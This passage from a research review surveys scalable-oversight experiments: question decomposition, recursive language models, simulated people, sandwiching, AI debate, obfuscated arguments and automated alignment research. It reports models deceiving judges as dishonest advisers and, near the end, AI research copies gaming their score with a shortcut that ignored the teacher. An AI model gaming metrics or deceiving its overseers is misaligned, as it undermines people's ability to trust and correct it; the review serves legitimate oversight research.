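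The study did not compare the tree with a single model trained to summarise whole books. Such a model would have needed a far larger context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). That obstacle has mostly gone. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, can read 272,000.

### What isolation costs

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting up a question makes a model's reasoning easier to check. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness differs from fidelity, which means matching a person or HCH.

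The team, mostly at Anthropic, used a relative of the company's Claude 1.3 model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. An example is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. They compared three methods:

- **Chain of thought:** The model reasons step by step in ordinary prose.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** The model writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is, and answers them in the same text.
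- **Factored decomposition:** The model writes the subquestions, but each one goes to a fresh copy that cannot see the original question. The model then reads the answers and chooses.

The model picked the subquestions itself, after seeing 14 worked examples.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
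| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Correct answers when the user suggests a wrong one | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Asking subquestions barely lowered the model's accuracy on these short questions. Answering them in isolation, which is the part that matters for factored cognition, lowered it by another 3.8 points. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain of thought's improvement over that baseline.

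In return, the reasoning became more faithful. The researchers inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. Under chain of thought, the final answer rarely changed, which suggests the model was not relying much on what it had written. Under factored decomposition, the answer changed a third of the time. This makes a tree easier to audit, but a mistake in one node is also more likely to make the final answer wrong.

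Isolation also reduced the loss of accuracy when a user suggested a wrong answer. Factored decomposition lost 9.2 points, compared with 21.3 for chain of thought, because the copies that answered the subquestions never saw the suggestion. In another test, making A the right answer in every worked example had little effect on any of the three methods.

The model also sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, a mistake people made in human trees too. When the copies could not answer these subquestions, the model repeated them.

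### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model design its own tree while it works. Their system stores a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The top model is given the input's length, its beginning and a way to open parts of it. It writes programs that search the text, split it and call a model on as many pieces as necessary. The results go into other variables, and the top model receives only a short extract of anything its programs print.

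This is very close to Ought's pointers, which let a worker pass a book along without reading it. The main difference is that a worker in Ought's tree writes each subquestion by hand, while a model can write a loop that sends out thousands.

The number of levels below the top model is the recursion depth. At depth 0 the model can write programs but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls of their own. In the main experiments, GPT-5 was at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the calls:

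| | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Comparing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| Depth 1 | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Depth 2 | 66 | 92 | 57 | 66 |
| Depth 3 | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Comparing depth 0 with the rows below it isolates the effect of delegation. In the research task, the documents came to at least 6 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read. Nearly all the improvement came from storing them outside the model, and delegation added about four points at most. Delegation helped much more in the last two tasks, which require a judgment about almost every line or pair of lines. A program that can find keywords still can't make these judgments, such as what kind of question a sentence is. These two tasks had only 50 and 20 questions, so the small differences could be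 noise.

At depth 1, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 to $0.99, depending on the task. GPT-5 alone cost $0.13 to $0.16 on the tasks where its costs are known. The typical recursive run cost less than a plain call to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average above that of a plain call.

Extra depth sometimes lowers performance. When Zhang and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-Coder, its score on the code questions fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3. It often made errors in its programs, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek v3.2. Depth 1 raised its score on the labelling task from 0% to 42.1%, but at depth 2 it made endless further calls. On a simple search task, recursion cut its accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per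 question from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Each condition had only 20 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a slowdown of almost a hundredfold.

The choice of decomposition also mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, with three levels of help:

| | All problems | Mathematics | Computer science | Logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
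| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 86.7% |
| Recursive, with hints on how to split the problem | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

The recursive model did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone on mathematics and computer science without hints, but better on everything with them. The people who wrote the hints played a role like Alice's team in William Saunders's argument, where the team works out in advance how others should split up questions. So part of the overall 27-point gain came from human advice.

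Models can also learn to recurse better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of recursive runs from an unrelated set of tasks, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%.

Other researchers have built recursion into the way the model generates text. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), each call opens a fresh context, and the model reads only that context until it returns an answer. If the calls never return, the output is undefined, which is the problem Kennaway raised about HCH. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design to compare ways of training. These models are structured very much like an HCH tree, because each call receives its own subproblem and passes only an answer upward, but they don't include a human.

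### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, left the model no choice in how to split the task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

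2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed once there were more than five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues made a separate model call for each move. The model received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. In Ought's terms, this is a relay rather than a tree. Relay's players had struggled with notes that took up most of their turn, but here everything the next worker needs fits into a few lines.

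For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format. Short replies were wrong about 0.1% of the time, but replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding overlong or misformatted replies also made it rarer for the first two votes on a move to both be wrong, which mattered because voting cannot remove errors that the votes share. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no errors.

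The job took more than three million calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. The team estimated that the other commercial models it considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. Using one call for several moves would not have saved money, because the votes would then have to match on the whole sequence of moves, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the sequence's length.

This is a huge improvement over a single model's attempt, but a short computer program also solves the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. They supplied the strategy themselves, though it was the one that models most often suggest when asked. In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed ways to split up large multiplications and voted on the proposals. The results were promising,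 but people already know how to split up multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question how to find good decompositions automatically.

### Delegating to other agents

AI programming agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can hand parts of a job to other agents that work in separate contexts. The lead model decides what to delegate as it works, which makes it the closest commercial equivalent of a worker in an HCH tree. However, there is little evidence about how much the delegation itself contributes.

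Zhang and colleagues argue that the lead model in most such systems can make only a few requests because it must write out each one separately. They tested CodeAct, a GPT-5 agent, with the ability to call other models. On the pairs task, it scored 28 and cost $1.11 per question. With a search tool instead, it scored 25 and cost $0.75, so delegation added little to the score. The recursive model at depth 1 scored 58 and cost $0.33.

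Claude Code scored 6.5 on the same task at $2.99 per question, but it scored 84 on the research task when it could keep the long documents in a file. Another agent, OpenCode, scored 94 on the research task, slightly more than any of the recursive models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of delegation, since Claude Code ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.1, and nobody ran the same agent with delegation switched off. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 are also old by late 2026, and newer models may delegate much better.

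In these systems, a person sets the task and may check the result. The agents in between use whatever judgment they acquired in training, and no one has tried to make them answer as a particular person would.

### How well a model stands in for one person

Social scientists have measured how well a model can imitate a particular person, because they want to try out surveys and experiments on simulated people before paying real ones.

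The most detailed study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised with newer models. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. For each participant, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some of this material, without the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would.

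On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, these methods matched the participants' first answers as follows:

| Prediction | Matching answers |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
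| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation without special training reaches 92% of a person's agreement with themselves (72.8 / 79.5). This figure overstates how well the simulation does, because always guessing the most common answer reaches 75% (59.3 / 79.5). If we measure from that guess, the simulation covers (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 67%, of the distance to a person's self-agreement, and the specially trained model covers 79%.

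These gains seem to reflect the individual. The combined simulation agreed with its own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 64% of the time. The simulation based on age, gender and similar facts agreed more often with the generic simulation than with the person it was supposed to represent.

In the economic games, by contrast, the interviews and surveys did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group average missed by 0.28. Participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated people maximised their earnings more than the real ones did. A model given two hours of conversation with someone can therefore predict many of their opinions and still fail to predict what they will do when money is at stake. This is a serious gap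 for a tree that has to make decisions on Hugh's behalf.

A separate dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), models built from it predict people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the accuracy with which people match their own earlier answers when they repeat the tasks. But the models reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

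Such accuracy scores can make a simulation look better than it is. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 studies with the same participants, divides the average error by the range of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose half of the participants answer 3 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. A model that always answers 3 is wrong by half a point on average, so it scores 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%, even though it gives everyone the same answer. For this reason, the same studies also check whether the people who gave higher answers have simulations that gave higher answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) adds a test of whether a simulation reproduces one person's pattern of answers across many questions. A replacement for Hugh should pass both tests.

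Another option is to use the model only where it is confident. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model answers some of a person's survey questions, and an answer is kept only if the model gives it a probability above 75%. The person answers the rest. Jessica Taylor's prediction scheme likewise falls back on the real person whenever the AI can't predict what they would say. In a tree, this would protect Hugh's judgment only if the model became less confident on the rare questions where Hugh would notice something wrong.

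### What survey answers leave out

The studies of simulated people used survey questions, which take a few seconds to answer. They didn't measure how well a simulated person does the work in one of Ought's trees, where a worker has up to 15 minutes to decide what to ask, judge whether the replies make sense, and write notes for a stranger. They also didn't test learning, such as whether a simulated Hugh would change his mind after reading the same evidence as the real one.

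Measuring these skills would be harder than scoring a survey, because there is no single right way for Hugh to split a question. Today he might start comparing two transit systems by their costs, and two weeks later he might start with their passenger numbers. The difference would not matter if both approaches led him to the same choice.

Exact agreement at every node is therefore too strict a standard for a whole tree. Suppose Hugh answered each question in the eight-node tree for n³ − n only as consistently as people answer the General Social Survey. If his answers varied independently, two runs would agree at every node with probability 0.795⁸, or 16%. The probability for a run with Hugh and a run with the combined simulation would be 0.728⁸, or 8%. People are surely more consistent about lemmas than about their confidence in the government, and many differences at individual nodes would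 not affect the conclusion. But survey results alone aren't enough to estimate how often the final answers would differ, so experimenters would have to run the same tree with real people and with their simulations, then compare the results.

### Helping models and replacing people

Two separate claims are easy to confuse when interpreting these results. The first is that decomposition helps language models. The second is that a tree of imitated humans is competitive with a model trained end to end, that is, directly on the whole task.

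| Experiment | Who chose the split | Main rival on the same task | Human judgment in the nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterated amplification | A hand-written program | A model trained on correct answers, which learned slightly faster | None |
| Book summaries | A fixed rule | People who had read the book, who did much better | Training on people's preferences at each node |
| Factored decomposition | The model, after 14 examples | The same model reasoning in one text, which was 4.2 points more accurate | General training only |
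| Recursive language models | The model, sometimes with hints | The same model without recursion, which did worse on most tasks | General training only |
| Towers of Hanoi | The researchers | A single model, which fails, and a short program, which succeeds | General training only |

There is good evidence that decomposition helps when the input is too long for a model to read or when a task has too many steps for the model to get them all right. Decomposition can reduce accuracy on short questions that fit easily into one context. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Think, But Don't Overthink* reports that recursion reduced the accuracy of Kimi K2, a model that already handles long inputs well.

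None of these experiments tests whether a tree of imitated humans is competitive. The 2018 experiment compared amplification with end-to-end training, but there was no human to imitate. In the book experiment, people's judgments shaped every node, but no end-to-end model was available for comparison. The successful recursive systems are built from GPT-5 and similar models, whose abilities come from training on far more than one person's judgment. Their success is a reason to put strong models in a tree, but it doesn't show how well the tree would work if each node could do only what Hugh can do in 15 minutes.

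A direct comparison would train two copies of the same base model with equal compute. One would learn by amplification from records of people splitting up and answering real questions. The other would train directly on whole tasks, with experts scoring its results. Researchers would then test both on new questions of the same kind. Collecting enough records is probably the main obstacle, since the 2018 experiment needed thousands of calls to H even for simple decompositions, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more.

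## Tests of assisted non-experts against experts

To compare a tree with a model trained directly on whole tasks, researchers need someone to score the answers, and HCH can't supply an answer key. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed getting the key from experts. She called the method sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between the abilities of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

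1. Researchers choose a task on which a model could do better than ordinary people but not as well as experts.
2. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like. The experts may not help them, and they may not consult anything the experts have written.
3. The experts see the results only at the end, when they score them.

One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. GPT-3's training data included more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated and amateur advice. People without medical training would have to get only the sound advice out of the model. If doctors later approved the answers, researchers would have some reason to trust the same technique on questions that no doctor can check.

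The doctors' verdict is the ground truth that HCH lacks. It measures competence, though, and not fidelity to one person's judgment.

### Whether sandwiching tests decomposition

Sandwiching specifies how to score an attempt but not which technique to use. Cotra listed several techniques, including splitting the problem among many people, with HCH as her example, and training a model to explain technical terms. So if non-experts succeed by chatting with a model, their success provides no evidence about HCH trees.

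Some supporters of HCH saw a closer connection between HCH and sandwiching. John Wentworth had given the example of a business owner who cannot judge a contract because he doesn't know the law. Rohin Shah suggested that the owner might be able to judge it after studying law for a year, and that a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies of him might do as well without any of them studying that long. On this view, an HCH tree is one way to get expert-level judgment from non-experts, and sandwiching tests whether it has worked.

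Another supporter imagined choosing where to live by sending one clone to study the safety of each neighbourhood, another to study its prices, and so on. A sceptic in the same discussion replied that the supporter was just assuming the problem splits into parts, and saw no reason to expect HCH to resemble one person thinking for a long time. Shah agreed that HCH need not literally resemble this. He thought the safety argument needs only the claim that a large team of non-experts can be as capable as an expert.

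Sandwiching could test that claim only if the rules limited everyone to short turns on isolated pieces of the task. Ought's experiment with film reviews, a year before Cotra's proposal, comes closest to this. The later studies let one person see everything the advisers chose to present.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first demonstration with a 52-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. They answered multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

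| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed 55% of the gap between one unassisted person's score and the experts' score on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Some of this gain came from the model's own ability. Adding a person closed 40% of the gap between the model's best score alone and the experts' score on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY.

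The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant in each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, so they were not really non-experts. Excluding them was reasonable, but it made it harder to notice people whom the model fails to help. No experts took part, since both tests come with answer keys. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible for questions that experts can't answer either.

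The model also made participants overconfident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose by only 18 points. When the four-person vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and they knew too little to object. In a tree, a worker who accepted a false claim this way would pass the error upwards without signaling doubt.

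Some participants worked out a simple form of decomposition on their own. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask for definitions and individual facts before asking the whole question. They also put each of the four options to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to remove its earlier replies from the context. They cleared it twice per question on average. This is essentially a one-level tree in which a person consults several fresh copies of an assistant. Bowman and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

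### Why early debates failed and a later one worked

Debate gives the non-expert two opposing advisers. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes compared it with iterated amplification. In debate, two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's, instead of handing out all the subtasks.

The first tests with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either a right or a wrong answer, supported by up to three quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story and one argument for each answer. Seeing the quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

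The writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74.8% for judges who saw only the quotations.

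*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a positive result with questions from the same source. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with "consultancy", where a single expert has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. The paper estimates that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. Debate closed 80% of the gap between guessing and that score, and consultancy closed 56%.

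The designs differed in several ways at once:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | Arguments, then rebuttals | Rounds continue until the judge stops |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Allowed in every round |
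| Advocates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Baseline | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | One expert |

The different baselines probably matter a lot. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has good quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps someone who would otherwise depend on one. Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, so their result does not contradict the earlier ones. However, the amount of quoted text cannot explain debate's advantage, because the single experts revealed more of the story than the debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%) and their judges still did worse.

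Their analysis of mistakes suggests that an opponent helps because it has a reason to produce evidence that a dishonest expert may withhold. In 52% of the wrong verdicts under consultancy, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest expert. In 46% of the wrong verdicts under debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply, which judges could avoid by waiting.

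The ten-point difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The comparison is also less certain because the team added consultancy several months into the project, and the mix of participants changed over time.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

One advantage of science-fiction stories is that judges begin with no opinion about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19 because people already have opinions on the subject. The researchers recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the advisers.

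Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people who accepted the consensus started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics also did better with debate than with a single adviser, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic, which made many of them likely to choose the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultation with one adviser.

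The rise of 16 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group began ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and because guessing would score 50%. With about 100 people per condition, the nine-point difference between the final scores is weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the results of the two earlier comparisons between debate and a single adviser.

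Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. When votes were weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussion did not help, as people in discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for trees, whose workers can vote on a question without meeting.

However, voting doesn't help against a weakness that all the judges share. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of presentation, which moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge,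 so a typical attempt might have less effect. But they didn't tailor the manipulation to each reader, which might have made it more effective.

Speaking order, an incidental feature of the format, affected accuracy more than the manipulation did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

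An obfuscated argument can mislead even an unbiased, attentive judge because it has so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after tests with human debaters and judges.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring contest. Mathematicians know that it has prime factors but not what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks a number X and makes two claims:

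- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these is false, but the honest debater does not know which one to attack. Someone who always knew could find the smaller factor in about 1,000 rounds by halving the range each time. So to win reliably, the honest debater would have to factor the number.

The honest debater has a good argument, based on a quick test that detects composite numbers. But the dishonest debater can copy the complaint by saying that some step in the proof behind the test must be wrong, without saying which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably tell these two arguments apart because they look different. They were more worried about ordinary physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they could build a false argument that seemed indistinguishable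 from an honest one.

The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then do the same with further subclaims. A debater with a wrong answer ends up making many false assumptions that sound reasonable, and even the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

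Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater at the bottom of the argument, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable.

They concluded that judges can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. If one bad step can ruin an argument with 1,111 steps, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 0.9% chance of finding that step. If it takes at least 100 bad steps to ruin the argument, 50 random checks will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

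A complete human tree is less exposed to this problem because someone works on every step and has a chance to notice the flawed one. Debate takes less work because it follows only one path, but it fails if nobody knows which path leads to the flaw. Writing out the whole argument is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may have a short computation for an answer while the version that people can check is too long for it to produce. Barnes and Christiano expected the same limit to affect iterated amplification, which is also supposed to draw on reasoning too large for anyone to read.

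### The reply from prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The opponent (the estimator) assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and the first debater (the prover) must challenge one of those probabilities. The debate then moves to the subclaim it belongs to, and continues until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

In the RSA example, the estimator might give each of the two claims a 50% chance. To object, the prover has to say which claim deserves a higher probability, which requires knowing something about where the factor is. The prover, who made the argument, is therefore now responsible for finding the hidden fact.

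Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator, using not much more computing power than the prover, can always produce probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The construction plays the prover against itself, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first. A dishonest prover cannot win on average against such an estimator, even with an obfuscated argument.

An honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. The prover needs only one stable way to split the problem into parts it can solve.

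Their example is a programmer who submits a large code change. A reviewer may find no bug but still doubt each part. If the programmer supplies many reliable tests, the code as a whole can look sound even though no single test is conclusive. Without the tests, the reviewer gives low probabilities and the programmer cannot show that they are too low.

This is a real advance on the theoretical problem, but it may exclude many useful arguments. It seems likely to reject Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, which needed near-certainty at each of many steps. The theorem also assumes that debaters play very well, and only experiments can show whether trained models would come close enough to that level.

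### When the experts get stronger

All these methods are meant for systems that know far more than the person judging them. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the system becomes stronger relative to its overseer. A method that closes most of today's gap between non-experts and experts may therefore fail when the gap is larger.

The debate studies suggest that the decline depends on the method. Michael and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 as the advocate, which was much worse than the human debaters at choosing evidence. Judges were more accurate with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% against 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Human experts deceived judges in 40% of the consultations where they argued for the wrong answer, while GPT-4 did so in 13%. The results with GPT-4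 did not differ significantly from those with people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

In his 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reported a similar pattern in training. The accuracy of an AI judge rose from 73% to 78% as debaters based on Anthropic's Claude 2 learned to be more persuasive. He ended with two questions that are still open: what to do if the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge, and whether people have blind spots that training cannot remove.

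Debate can also make a weak judge less accurate. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge the same Claude Opus 4.5 debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. The human judges were not experts either, but they improved. So the size of the gap between judge and debaters does not predict the outcome by itself, and the judge's particular weaknesses seem to matter too.

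### AI systems as the researchers

By 2026 researchers were testing whether AI could improve the oversight methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which a weak AI model replaces the non-experts in the sandwiching setup. The weak model teaches a stronger one by giving it examples of answers it considers good. The score is the fraction the strong model recovers of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own best possible performance.

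Two human researchers spent seven days refining the best known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies used 800 hours of research time in total, which cost about $18,000. The humans would have worked roughly 112 hours if they kept to eight-hour days, so the copies had about seven times as much labour, though it cost only $22 an hour.

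The best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and partly to programming (0.47). It made no statistically significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic tried only one idea in that test, with a simple scoring method, but also noted that the copies tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

The copies also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify such tricks because people still understood what the copies had done.

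When all nine copies started from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Giving each copy a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point improved results a lot. Requiring them to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, then planning, then writing code made results much worse. Copies of one person in an HCH tree might converge in the same way, and the tree's designer could vary their instructions to prevent it.

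These results depend on having a score to improve. Anthropic chose the problem for that reason and acknowledged that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. It suggested that running many cheap experiments might make up for a poor sense of which ideas are promising. The hard part would then be judging whether the results are sound, and people in a tree that does research without a score would have to make such judgments at nearly every node.

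### From one judge to a tree

Most of these tests use one judge who sees the whole exchange. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the exchange was about 1,000 words, short enough to read easily in a 15-minute turn. Like a worker in an HCH tree, the judge knew very little of the story. But the judge remembered every earlier claim and could connect a quotation in the third round with one in the first, and no one had to write notes for a stranger or rely on a stranger's summary.

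The judge also had help from two debaters who had read the story and knew which passages mattered. A tree producing its own answers would lack this help. The experiments are therefore better evidence about factored evaluation, in which people judge answers that experts supply, than about whether many non-experts can replace the expert.

Accuracy that is good for one judge may also be too low for a tree. Suppose a dispute passes through four judges, as in Ought's reduced version of its game, and each is right 84% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

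0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

If three people voted at each point, the majority verdict would be right 93% of the time, and all four verdicts would be right 75% of the time. Carro and colleagues' results support voting, but Liu and colleagues found effects of style and speaking order that would push all three voters in the same direction.

Copies of one judge may gain even less from one another. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven judges with different models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were AIs, and copies of one person might behave differently, but nobody can test that.

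Researchers could use existing debates to measure how much accuracy is lost when judging is divided among several people. One group would read complete transcripts, as before. In a second group, each person would see a single disputed point and pass on only a verdict. Both groups would have the same total reading time per debate. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a language model was less accurate when it answered subquestions in isolation, but there is no comparable figure for people.

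## What the experiments can and cannot show about alignment

If a tree of 100 people answers difficult questions well, that does not show that a much larger tree of models imitating those people is safe to rely on. The size and the use of models could both change the results, nobody can check the larger tree's answers, and someone may be trying to make it fail. Even one person can answer well without being safe to rely on, as when a skilled accountant defrauds clients.

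Experiments with people are too small to show, just by counting harmful turns, that a very large tree would be free of them. Suppose people complete 1,000 turns and nobody deliberately does harm. The true rate of harmful turns could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate a clean run of 1,000 would happen about 5% of the time. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion nodes, 0.3% is 3.3 million harmful turns. To show that such a tree would probably contain fewer than one, experimenters would need about 3.3 billion clean turns, three times the number in the tree. A safety argument therefore has to cover what happens after someone writes a harmful answer, since the tree can tolerate many such answers if other workers usually catch them.

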